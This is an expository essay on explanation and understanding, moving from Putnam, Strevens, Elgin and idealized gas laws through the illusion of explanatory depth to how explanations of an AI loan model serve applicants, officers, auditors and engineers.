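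### When more detail makes an explanation worse

Even if explaining something means giving part of an ideal text, giving more of that text isn't always better. Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975) contains the best-known counterexample. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and that the peg's face measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, which is too long for the round hole.

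With enough computing power, someone could instead deduce from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board that no possible path takes the peg through the round hole. Putnam thought this deduction was either no explanation or a terrible one, because it hides the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation also works for any rigid peg of that size, whether wood or steel.

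Elliott Sober has replied that someone who prefers the atomic explanation is not mistaken. It applies to fewer pegs but gives more information about this one, including why it is rigid, which the geometrical explanation assumes. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which contrast we want explained. The geometry explains why the peg goes through one hole rather than the other, and the atoms explain why it keeps its shape rather than crumpling when we push.

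Michael Strevens turned Putnam's idea into a procedure in *Depth* (2008). We start with a set of true statements about the causes of an event that together entail that it happened. If we remove one and the others still entail the event, the one we removed made no difference, and we should leave it out. If we cannot remove a statement, we try to replace it with a less specific one. When a ten-kilogram cannonball breaks a window, for example, Mars pulls on the ball very slightly, but the window would have broken without that pull, so we leave it out. We also replace the ball's exact mass with "heavy enough". The statements that we cannot remove or weaken any further describe the difference-makers.

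Which details we can leave out depends on how precisely we describe the event. To explain why the glass broke into exactly these pieces, we need the ball's exact mass and perhaps even the gravitational pull of Mars.

The procedure also needs a restriction, because without one we could weaken "a heavy ball hit the window" to "a heavy ball hit the window or a singer shattered it with a high note". The weaker statement still entails that the window broke, but it would be absurd to prefer it as an explanation. Strevens therefore requires that the statements we keep describe a single kind of causal process. This is sensible, but it is not always clear when two processes are of the same kind.

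### Depth and detail

Some explanations are nevertheless deeper than others. The mechanic's explanation of a car was deeper than the driver's because it stayed correct under more changes. Hitchcock and Woodward measure depth this way in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, where they contrast Newton's explanation of the tides with the statement that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the gas pedal. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it still holds under such changes, and stresses that invariance comes in degrees. A generalization with exceptions can still be invariant to some degree, so an explanation does not need a strict law.

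Depth in this sense differs from the amount of detail. Suppose a kettle with a litre of water in it took four minutes to boil. One person explains this by describing the kettle's make, age and shape at length, and adding that this kettle always takes four minutes when it has a litre in it. Another gives a short formula:

time = mass × specific heat × rise in temperature ÷ power.

For a kilogram of water that starts at 20°C in a 1,400-watt kettle, this comes to 1 × 4,186 × 80 ÷ 1,400, or about 239 seconds. The first explanation contains more facts, but we can use only the second to work out that half a litre would take two minutes, or that a kettle with twice the power would too. The formula fails for a very weak kettle, which loses heat to the room almost as fast as it supplies it, so we have to add a term for the loss. A deeper explanation therefore sometimes needs more detail, but only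 about things that would make a difference if conditions changed.

This definition does not support Putnam's view of the peg. If we heated the peg until it was soft, the geometrical explanation would fail, while a complete account of the atoms would still be correct. The account of the atoms therefore seems deeper by Hitchcock and Woodward's standard. Weslake's *Explanatory Depth* defends a different view, on which explanations in sciences such as biology can be deeper than those in fundamental physics. An explanation can be general in at least two ways, by covering many changes to one thing or by covering many different things. Someone about to put this peg in a furnace needs an explanation that covers changes to the peg, while a carpenter who uses all sorts of pegs needs one that covers different pegs.

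### The child who learns that humans descended from apes

So far, everything left in the explanation has been true. Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that people can understand a subject even when some of their main beliefs about it are false. One of her examples is a child in second grade who learns that human beings descended from apes. On a more sophisticated view, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor, which was not, strictly speaking, an ape. Elgin's argument goes roughly as follows:

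1. The child's belief is central to her view of human evolution.
2. The belief is false.
3. The child has some understanding of human evolution, and more than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve.
4. So a person can have some understanding of a subject although a central belief of hers is false.

Philosophers express the conclusion by saying that understanding is not factive, whereas knowledge is, since nobody can know something false.

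The second premise is open to question because many biologists now use "ape" for a whole branch of the family tree, including the common ancestor and humans. In their usage, the child's sentence is true. But the argument still holds, because she may well take the sentence to mean that humans came from animals like the chimpanzees at the zoo, which is false.

Elgin gives a similar example from astronomy. Copernicus believed that the Earth moves around the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers today speak only of how the Earth and the sun move relative to each other. Each step improved our understanding, even though at least the earlier theories made central claims that were strictly false.

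Kvanvig holds that someone can understand a subject despite having false beliefs about peripheral matters, but not about central ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this view, one false central belief would deprive someone of understanding even if all her other beliefs about a large subject were true. The view also leaves open which beliefs are central. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, suggests that a belief is central if being wrong about it would make a person much less reliable at making predictions and drawing conclusions about the subject. Someone who thinks that socialist realism began in Russia in 1931 rather than 1932 will get little else wrong about modern Russian history. But a family that wrongly believes a relative in prison is a murderer will be wrong about his character, his motives and much of what he is likely to do.

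Gordon uses this to defend Kvanvig against the example of Copernicus. Copernicus did not understand the cosmos, and nobody does, but he did understand how the Earth is related to the sun. His false belief that the sun has a fixed place in absolute space was not central to that understanding. This argument works well for absolute space but less well for the circular orbits, which are part of how the Earth is related to the sun. The error did little harm for the Earth, whose orbit is nearly circular, but it mattered much more for Mars.

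The child's case is similar. In second grade she may have to say whether there have always been people, or whether we are related to chimpanzees, and she will get both right because the answers depend on her true belief that humans descended from earlier animals of another kind. A biology student with the same false belief would make a mistake as soon as she had to draw a family tree. If centrality depends on the questions in this way, Kvanvig can agree that the child understands human evolution by the standards of her class, which is close to what Elgin says.

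Carter and Gordon object that views like Elgin's make it hard to see why people appeal to the facts at all when they decide whether someone understands. Elgin answers that understanding has to respect the facts without mirroring them. In *True Enough*, she calls the useful falsehoods "felicitous" and says they give us access to features they share with the facts. A theory that contains them still has testable consequences, so the facts can still refute it.

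### Whether only the true part does the work

Someone who thinks understanding depends on truth can say that the child understands a little because part of what she believes is true, and that she will understand more as truth replaces the rest. Elgin answers that scientists do not always replace their falsehoods. Physicists know that gas molecules take up space and attract one another, but they still explain how gases behave by assuming that the molecules do neither.

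Pritchard replies that these physicists accept the assumption as a useful fiction, meaning that they are willing to reason from it without believing it. A physicist who took it for a fact would understand gases less well. Elgin grants the distinction between belief and acceptance, but holds that what people accept is also part of their understanding.

According to Strevens, a physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero is making the true point that these forces make no difference to what she is explaining. Khalifa, who asks only for an approximately true explanation, holds that idealizations merely help people reach one. Ross, who defends a strict link between understanding and truth, notes that people can recover true beliefs from partly false information. On all these views, the falsehood can help people understand but is not part of their understanding.

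Doyle, Egan and colleagues give the most detailed argument on the other side in *Non-Factive Understanding*. They say that to show that understanding is not factive, we need a false statement that gives us at least as much understanding of something as we would have if we dropped the statement or replaced it with a more accurate one. Their example is the derivation of the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of particles, T the temperature and k a constant.

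The derivation starts from the partition function Z, which adds up all the states that the gas could be in, weighted by their relative probabilities. If the particles do not affect one another, Z splits into N equal factors, one for each particle. Doubling the volume doubles the number of places where a particle can be, so each factor is proportional to V, and Z is proportional to Vᴺ. The pressure then follows:

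P = kT · d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V.

If the particles interact, Z no longer splits into a separate factor for each particle, and we have to sum over the positions of all the particles at once. The false assumption that they don't interact therefore makes the calculation possible. It also shows that we can derive the law without considering forces between particles.

A more accurate derivation does exist. Physicists can write the behaviour of a real gas as a series, the virial expansion:

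PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …,

where B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, C those between triplets, and so on. When the gas is thin enough, all the terms after the 1 become negligible, which leaves the ideal gas law. Unlike the simpler derivation, this one explains why we can ignore the interactions. Doyle and colleagues reply that the calculation is harder, that it shows less clearly that interactions are irrelevant, and that it needs an idealization of its own, because it treats the volume and the number of particles as infinite. They conclude that neither derivation is better overall. (Khalifa is one of the four, although his book of the following year takes the other side.)

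The tie is questionable. A physicist who knows both derivations surely understands the law better than one who knows only the simpler one, because she has learned a truth about when the assumption is safe. But this compares having two derivations with having one, whereas Doyle and colleagues compare using a falsehood with replacing it. They could answer that someone who knew only the virial expansion would also gain from learning the simpler derivation.

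Their example of liquid helium is harder for their opponents. If physicists treat helium-4 as a gas of particles that do not interact, which is far from true of a liquid, they can predict that it will change into an unusual state at 3.3 kelvin. It does change, becoming a superfluid, but at 2.17 kelvin. Strevens cannot say that the interactions make no difference, because the predicted temperature is about half again too high. He could say that they affect only the temperature of the change, not whether it happens. That would preserve the idea that the true part of the model does the explaining, but only by choosing what to explain so that the idealization fits.

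Much of the dispute about idealizations depends on what is being explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Strevens wants to explain that a gas expanded, while Angela Potochnik wants to explain a particular gas in a particular container, and that they might largely agree if they were explaining the same thing. Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that idealizations help because they are false. Game theorists explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments by the same pattern, in which cooperating benefits everyone involved, and they assume that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Replacing this assumption with the real genetics of bacteria would make the explanation more accurate, but it would no longer apply to governments and the pattern would be harder to see.

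Potochnik grants that the game theorists have found a truth about the pattern, even if they have said something false about the bacteria, but points out that they set out to explain the bacteria. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin likewise says that the regularities a model reveals are real, but that many of them show up only under idealizing assumptions. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, she even says that an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand the patterns in how fluids move. This is hard to accept, because an omniscient God would already know the patterns along with all the details. The case for idealizations is better if it rests on the limits of human minds.

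Another objection is that we often cannot separate a model's true part from its false part. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice argues that many of the best scientific models distort their subjects as a whole. He thinks such a model can still explain if systems with very different parts show the same large-scale behaviour, because the distorted system then behaves like the real one. If he is right, it is sometimes unclear what it means to say that only the true part explains.

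As Potochnik observes, both sides accept that idealizations help scientists understand things and that understanding still requires some accuracy. They disagree about whether a falsehood is part of someone's understanding or a means to it. Either way, anyone who uses the falsehood needs to know where it will fail.

### A mole of carbon dioxide

Ladyman, in *Idealization*, notes that real gases depart from the ideal gas laws, sometimes significantly. How significantly depends on the conditions. For one mole of gas the ideal law is PV = RT, where R is the gas constant. The van der Waals equation corrects it for the two false assumptions:

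(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT.

Here *a* allows for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the space they take up. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.59 and *b* about 0.043, with volumes in litres and pressures in atmospheres. At 300 K (about 27°C), RT is about 24.6.

In a volume of 24.6 litres, the ideal law gives a pressure of 1.001 atmospheres, which is about 0.4% more than the van der Waals equation gives. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the ideal law gives about 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation about 39. The ideal figure is now a quarter too high. As long as the gas is not too dense, the van der Waals equation is approximately

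PV/RT ≈ 1 + (b − a/RT)/V ≈ 1 − 0.103/V,

so the error roughly doubles each time we halve the volume. (The van der Waals equation is itself only an approximation, though a much better one here.)

A pupil who collects carbon dioxide in a large bag at ordinary pressure can ignore the ideal law's 0.4% error, since she probably cannot measure the volume that accurately. But suppose a technician wants exactly one mole in a half-litre bottle. He calculates from the ideal law that the pressure should be 49 atmospheres, and lets gas in until the gauge shows this. By the van der Waals equation, the bottle then holds about 1.36 moles, which would ruin any experiment that needed one mole.

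The same false assumptions can be harmless even in the half-litre bottle. Someone who asks why the pressure rises when the bottle gets warmer can learn from the ideal model that faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. But the model can't explain why carbon dioxide turns into a liquid when we compress it further, because the molecules condense by attracting one another and the model leaves that attraction out. By Strevens's test, attraction makes a difference to the condensation but not to the rise in pressure.

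Correcting only one of the falsehoods is also risky. If the technician allows for the size of the molecules but not for their attraction, his answer for the half-litre bottle rises from 49 atmospheres to almost 54, further from 39. The two errors partly cancel, so he gets a closer answer by ignoring both size and attraction than by ignoring attraction alone. This fits Rice's view that we cannot always judge the parts of a model separately.

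Moti Mizrahi argues against Elgin that understanding improves as more accurate equations, such as the van der Waals equation, replace the ideal gas law. Doyle and colleagues answer that this changes the subject, because explaining a different equation is not a better way of explaining the ideal gas law. They add that, by Mizrahi's reasoning, every gas equation would be only a step towards the virial expansion, yet scientists keep devising others with constants fitted to measurements. Their answer is fair if we want to understand the law, but the technician wants to understand the gas in his bottle, and for him the van der Waals equation is an improvement. It is also deeper than the ideal gas law in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because it holds over a wider range of volumes.

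### When a simplification misleads

These cases suggest that a simplification misleads someone if it leads her to a wrong answer to a question she needs to answer for her purpose, the error is too large for that purpose, and she has no warning of it. To test a simplification, we list the questions she will have to answer, answer each one using the simplification and then using the most accurate account we have, and compare the results.

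The pupil with the bag passes because her error is too small to matter. The technician fails, but he would have been safe if he had known that the ideal gas law is unreliable at high pressures, because he could have looked up a better equation. The child who learned about apes is safe until someone asks her why there are still apes if humans descended from them. If she thinks the lesson was about chimpanzees, she may find this a good objection to evolution.

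A true explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. "The mayor has paresis because he had untreated syphilis" is correct, but someone who hears it may wrongly conclude that most people with untreated syphilis will get paresis. Someone deciding what to tell a patient needs to know that most will not.

The warning can be short. In *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, Jones argues that the conditions limiting where an idealized hypothesis applies are part of its content, and that the hypothesis need not be false when they are included. For example, the ideal gas law is accurate to within about 1% for carbon dioxide at 300 K if each mole occupies at least about ten litres. That statement is true and almost as easy to use as the law alone.

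The test is seriously limited because only someone who has a more accurate account can carry it out, and the people who rely on a simplification usually don't have one. A teacher can run it for her pupils, and an engineer who supplies a simplified stand-in for an AI model can run it if she knows enough about the original. But neither of them can foresee every use. The pupil with the bag may become a technician, and if nobody told her about the ten litres, she will have no reason to doubt a law that has always worked.

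## How well people judge their own understanding

Even without a warning, the technician could have protected himself by noticing that he did not know when the gas law stops working. People can stop at the right level of explanation only if they can tell which level they have reached. Hempel distrusted the feeling of understanding, and psychologists have since found that people often think they understand more than they do.

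### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale, published *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, a series of twelve studies. Sixteen Yale graduate students took part in the first and 33 undergraduates in the second. The steps, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out, were roughly these:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 by looking at examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding of a device.
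2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, and rated their understanding again.
4. They answered a diagnostic question about each of the four, which they could get right only if they understood the mechanism, and gave another rating. For a cylinder lock, the question was how to pick it.
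5. They read an expert's explanation and rated themselves once more.

Steven Sloman told Gareth Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone* that people, on average, first rated their understanding at about the middle of the scale. They gave lower ratings after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. "Depth" here means how many layers of mechanism someone can describe, which is slightly different from Hitchcock and Woodward's sense of how many changes an explanation survives. But a person who cannot say how a lock works usually also cannot say what would happen if one of its pins broke.

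People were more accurate about other kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts (the capitals of countries), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of films). Participants overestimated their knowledge of these less than their knowledge of causal mechanisms, so they were not just overconfident about everything. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found a similar contrast in children. In two studies with 48 children from each of three school years, the youngest in kindergarten, the children overestimated their understanding of devices but not of procedures.

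A fall in the ratings does not prove that the first rating was the mistaken one. Someone may understand a zipper quite well, explain it clumsily in writing, and then rate herself too low. The diagnostic question helps because it gives her some evidence besides her own explanation. Regression to the mean is a less serious worry. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, it accounts for some of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of unskilled people to overrate their skills. It would also lower the ratings in these experiments if the experimenters had picked the devices each person rated highest. But they chose the devices beforehand, so chance errors in the first ratings should roughly cancel out.

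### Why the feeling misleads

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four causes, summarised in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021). One is that people overestimate how much they remember of what they have seen. Most people can picture a bicycle, but when they try to draw one they may find that they don't know which wheel the chain drives. Another is that being able to name a thing's parts feels like knowing how they work. Someone who can list the handle, tank and bowl of a toilet may not realise that she doesn't know what makes the bowl empty.

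The other two causes help explain why facts and procedures differ from explanations. People can tell when they have named a capital or cooked the pasta, but an explanation of how a toilet works has no obvious end point. People also have much less practice giving explanations than recalling facts or following procedures. Wilson and Marsh studied which features of people's own explanations make them see the gap. As the title of their paper, *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, indicates, one of these features is how complete the explanation seems to the person giving it.

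People may also answer an easier question than the one the experimenter meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a loudspeaker, who asks "How does this work?" He wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. If people interpret the experimenter's question in the same way, a high first rating may accurately reflect how well they know how to use the device. Khalifa's driver, who understood his car well enough to drive it, would rate himself highly for the same reason. Part of the illusion would then come from misunderstanding the question. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since Rozenblit and Keil showed participants examples of what each level of the scale meant before they rated anything, though participants could easily have forgotten those examples by the fortieth device.

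Finally, people may mistake what experts know for something they know themselves. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this by describing made-up natural phenomena, including a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain, without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than when they read that scientists did not understand it yet. Brown University (2016), where Sloman works, described the effect as small but consistent. The first of the four experiments had 69 participants, and the ratings were low in both conditions, as they should have been. Because most of the earlier evidence came from more individualistic societies, *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, by Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, later tested the prediction in China and found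 the effect there too.

Participants rated their own understanding of the glowing rock higher when told that scientists understood it, but not when the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. The higher ratings therefore can't come from a sensible inference that the rock is the sort of thing people can understand, because a secret explanation would support that inference equally well. The ratings seem to depend on whether people think they could get the explanation. A more charitable interpretation is that some participants may have taken "How well do you understand this?" to include what they could easily find out. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* applies the same idea to search engines and AI systems, and predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

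### Replications and doubts

The basic result has held up well. Researchers have found the fall in ratings among experts as well as novices, and for voting and mental disorders as well as machines. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. They were testing whether power makes the illusion worse, and it had only a small effect. Explaining once does not seem to remove the illusion. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who repeated the procedure lowered their ratings again, by more than the first time.

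The meaning of this fall in ratings is less certain. In the three preregistered studies of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works then reported knowing less about how snow forms, and the same happened with other pairs of topics. Finding a gap in what they knew about zippers wouldn't by itself lower their ratings for snow, so at least part of the fall is a general loss of confidence. Perhaps people reason, quite reasonably, that if they were wrong about zippers they are probably wrong about snow too. But someone who understands snow very well might then lower her rating without good reason. The size of the fall for zippers is therefore a poor measure of how much someone has overestimated her understanding of zippers.

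Exposing the illusion also helps less reliably than psychologists once hoped. Sloman and others repeated the experiment with political proposals such as a flat tax, emissions trading and sanctions on Iran. He reports in *Ignorance and the Community of Knowledge* that people who had to explain how a policy would work then felt they understood it less, whereas people who gave reasons for supporting or opposing it did not. This makes sense because someone can have a reason for wanting a flat tax ("it's fair") without any idea of its effects.

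*Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* later found the same fall in people's ratings of how well they understand policies, in a much larger sample. But an earlier finding about how explaining a policy changes people's attitudes to it has not replicated consistently. The same researchers expected people who had just discovered how little they understood to be more open to a persuasive argument, but found that they were less open. Knowing that one understands something badly may still be necessary for learning more about it.

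Petri Ylikoski argued in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists, like other people, overestimate the depth of their explanations. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, considers whether all scientists have this illusion, given that every scientific explanation is incomplete. He thinks they can avoid it by treating explanations as provisional. Scientists have the illusion only if they think an incomplete explanation is complete. Heck also recommends formal models and preregistration (writing down a prediction before collecting the data). Preregistration is a good remedy because a scientist who has written down her prediction cannot later persuade herself that she expected the result if she didn't.

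### Knowing whom to ask

In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil grants that laypeople's explanations are coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, but he does not conclude that ordinary understanding is worthless. Nobody could get by if doing so required a detailed theory of how things work. He argues that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, and that science succeeds anyway because scientists have learned to rely on what other people understand.

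Coarse knowledge makes this possible. A driver who hears a grinding noise when she brakes doesn't know what is grinding, but she knows that the noise has to do with the brakes, that brakes are mechanical, and that she needs a mechanic rather than someone who resprays cars. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor*, describe adults as having a strong sense of how knowledge clusters in other people's minds, which they use to find information and decide whom to defer to. Most people would guess, for instance, that someone who can explain why a ball bounces is more likely to know why a top stays upright than why prices rise, even if they couldn't explain any of the three themselves.

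In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil adds that people have skeletal frameworks of expectations, from which they build fuller theories when they need them. A person may never have thought about what is inside a thermostat, but she expects it to contain something that responds to heat, not colour. On this view, storing the details would be a waste, because she can get them from the device, the manual or a mechanic when the thermostat breaks. Wilkenfeld valued something similar in his own grasp of logic, which let him reconstruct a proof without having memorised it. He could do this himself, though, while Keil's layperson often has to hire someone.

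This is a convincing defence of partial understanding, but a weaker defence of misjudging how much one understands. The driver goes to the mechanic only if she realises that the problem is beyond her. If she thinks she understands brakes, she may try to fix them herself without using her sense of who knows what. The illusion is least dangerous where failure is obvious, as with a car that won't start, and more dangerous where a mistake can go unnoticed for years, as with how a pension works or whether a course of antibiotics has to be finished.

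People with coarse knowledge can also judge which profession to ask more reliably than which member of the profession is right. A patient may know that she needs a cardiologist but not which of two disagreeing cardiologists to believe. To choose well, she would need either to know more cardiology or to have indirect evidence, such as each doctor's record.

### An AI model that scores loans

Chromik and colleagues applied Rozenblit and Keil's design to explanations of a machine-learning model. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary website and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with the model's prediction of how likely the borrower was to miss a payment. The model, a random forest, used seven facts about each borrower and combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It was too complicated for anyone to follow as a whole.

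The explanations were local, meaning each covered a single prediction. A method called SHAP took the difference between a borrower's predicted risk and the average risk of 32%, and divided it among the facts about that borrower. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points. But the same fact may count for more or less with another borrower, because the model combines it with the others. The lenders therefore had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general.

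Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part in video calls with a moderator, and another 107 took part online on their own. A participant gave a rating of 1 if she thought she could say which facts the model used, a 4 if she thought she understood their relative importance, and a 7 if she thought she understood the exact effect of each value and how the values interacted. The average ratings were as follows.

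| | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | (omitted) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the model's answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, participants had to predict what the model would say about new borrowers. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would get about 1.9 right (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something from the explanations, but not much.

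Writing an explanation clearly lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, who spent nearly ten minutes exploring the explanations, compared with less than four for the online group. Online, the ratings hardly changed until people saw how badly they had done. This is a weaker version of the effect Rozenblit and Keil found, because their participants discovered the gap in their understanding when they tried to explain, while most of the online lenders had to be shown it. For anyone who hopes that users will notice on their own when they have misunderstood a model, this is more discouraging than the fall in ratings.

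People who had seen 16 predictions with no explanation already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale, and they lowered their ratings after seeing their test results. However, a low test score does not necessarily mean that a rating of 4 was too high. A 4 meant roughly that a lender knew credit history matters most and income hardly at all, and a lender could know this without being able to say whether a borrower's risk was above or below 60%. The test required a level of understanding closer to the top of the scale than to the middle. Chromik and colleagues also point out that they used one simplified task, and that doctors or professional risk managers might reason differently.

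Training in machine learning does not necessarily help. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists took the charts produced by explanation tools at face value and failed to use them to find faults in a model. In 2023 Greta Warren and colleagues found the illusion again with a system that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. Many studies of such tools still ask users how well they understand the model and treat a high answer as a success. By that measure, the explanations given to the online lenders worked, because the lenders' rating rose by 0.42.

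### Testing instead of asking

The alternative to relying on people's own judgment is to test what they can do, as teachers do. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports de Regt's view that scientists understand a theory if they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. An examiner can check for that ability without knowing how well the person feels they understand the theory.

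In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Kristian Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and de Regt proposed a set of tests built on this idea. They treat understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, and use three kinds of question to measure different levels of it. We can illustrate them with the tides:

- *Recall.* How many high tides does a typical coast have each day?
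- *Explanation.* Why are there two, when the moon passes overhead only once?
- *What if things were different.* What would happen to the tides if the moon were twice as far away?

Paula could learn the answer to the first question by heart, and her father Martin can answer the second with his two bulges of water. The third is harder for him, though he may guess that the tides would be weaker. The moon's effect on the tides falls with the cube of its distance, so at twice the distance it would shrink to an eighth. The sun's effect, now a little under half the moon's, would then be the larger, and high water would come at about the same times every day instead of almost an hour later each day. Martin could not work this out because he did not know that the sun affects the tides, but Hank could, at least roughly.

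The questions test abilities similar to those Hills describes, with recall added as the lowest level. The same questions can test both people and machines. Self-ratings are not suitable for this, because nobody knows how reliable a language model's rating of its own understanding would be.

The proposal is a plan for a benchmark, and its value will depend on which questions it includes and how much weight each gets. The three levels may not always come in the proposed order. A mechanic may know exactly what would happen if a valve stuck but be unable to explain it in words, so he would do well at the top level and badly at the one below. A dyslexic student may also, again, fail to show what she understands.

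Memorised answers are a larger problem, because a language model's training data may include what-if questions that have been published with their answers. Examiners therefore have to keep writing new questions that differ from the old ones in more than the numbers.

Even with new questions, the same score may mean different things for a person and a machine. A teacher who has taught many pupils knows which abilities go together, so she can assume that a pupil who can say what a more distant moon would do can also say what a heavier one would do. These abilities may not go together in the same way in a machine that learned from text, so examiners would have to test it on many more kinds of question than they would need for a pupil.

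A test of ability also doesn't measure what Rozenblit and Keil were studying, which is whether people know how well they will do. The examiner could easily measure this too by asking each person before the test how many of ten what-if questions she expects to get right, then subtracting her actual score. Someone who expects eight and gets three has overestimated her understanding by five questions. This is a better measure than a fall in ratings, because it does not depend on whether explaining one thing makes people less confident about everything else.

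Outside a classroom, there is usually no examiner, but a person can test herself before relying on an explanation. She can write down her answer to one what-if question, then look up the correct answer. The technician, for example, could have used the gas law to predict the pressure in a container for which the manufacturer publishes measurements.

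## Explaining one model's decision to different people

A person can test her understanding only if she can look up the right answers. A rejected loan applicant usually can't, because only the lender knows how its model decides. She depends on what the lender chooses to tell her, and even a true explanation may leave out what she most needs to know.

Suppose a lender subtracts an applicant's debt from her income, both in thousands, and approves the loan if at least 20 is left. For applicants under 30, it counts the debt twice. The rule is therefore

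income − k × debt ≥ 20,

where k is 2 for applicants under 30 and 1 for everyone else. A 27-year-old with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 40 − 24 = 16, so the lender refuses her. It tells her: "Cut your debt to 10 and you will be approved." This is true, since 40 − 20 = 20, and if all she wants is the loan, it is enough for her to act on. But a 35-year-old with the same income and debt scores 28 and gets the loan. She needs to know this if she wants to contest the refusal, and nothing in the lender's advice would lead her to suspect it.

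Many real credit models are opaque, meaning that their users, and often their makers, cannot understand how they work. The invented rule is short enough that we can check every explanation against it.

### What each person needs to be able to do

*Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) divides the people around an automated system into three groups. The applicant is one of the "affectees", people the system affects but who neither run nor build it. They need to know how the output would have differed if the input had been different. Users, such as a loan officer, need to know what the system is for and when it works. The officer doesn't need to know the arithmetic, but she should know whether the score is meaningful for a self-employed applicant whose income changes every month. Engineers need to know the internal process, such as whether somebody chose the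 doubling or a program fitted it to records of past defaults.

People belong to these groups because of their goals, not their jobs, so an applicant who wants to know how the model works inside counts as an engineer. But an applicant who wants to contest her refusal doesn't need to know that. "Cut your debt to 10" gives only one difference that would have got her the loan. She would also have got it with an income of 44, or at the age of 30. Zhou and Danks point out that affectees may need to know about factors they can't change. If the lender had listed all three, she could have planned for the loan and seen a reason to complain.

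*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) describes people's needs as six groups of abilities: recognizing what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting outputs, intervening to get a different output, explaining the system, and designing it. The later abilities tend to be harder, but the order is not strict. For example, someone may be able to explain exactly how the lender's rule works but not assess whether it is fair. The table applies these abilities to the lender.

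| Person and purpose | What she must be able to do | What the lender should tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant who wants the loan | Change her application so that it succeeds | A debt of 10 or an income of 44 would be enough |
| Applicant who wants to contest the refusal | Assess the decision | Debt counts twice under 30, and a 35-year-old with her finances scores 28 |
| Loan officer | Recognize what a score means and explain a refusal | What the score should predict, which factors it uses, and for whom it is unreliable |
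| Auditor | Assess the rule and predict its effect on whole groups | The complete rule, with approval and default rates by age |
| Engineer | Change the model, or design a better one | How the doubling got into the model, and what removing it would cost |

The auditor needs more than the rule, because she can't judge from the rule alone whether the lender has a good reason for it. She would want to know whether indebted borrowers under 30 default more often than older ones with the same finances, and by how much.

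Sheh and Monteath classify explanations by source, depth and scope. The source is either the model's own workings or a separate account that someone produces afterwards. Depth ranges from which inputs the model used, to how it used them, to how it came to use them that way. Scope is whether the explanation covers one decision or the model in general. "Your debt was too high" is shallow and narrow, while the engineer needs a much deeper and broader explanation. A bank buying a credit model could use this classification as a checklist, but would still have to decide who should get which explanation.

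### Whether the purpose belongs in the definition

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define explainability in terms of audience and purpose. On their definition, a decision is explainable, by a given explainer to a given audience, to the extent that the explainer can provide information that lets the audience draw the inferences they need. The purposes of the conversation determine which inferences those are. So we can't say how explainable the lender's decision is without saying to whom and for what purpose. The lender can explain the refusal in one sentence if the applicant wants to get the loan, but that sentence explains almost nothing if the applicant wants to contest the refusal.

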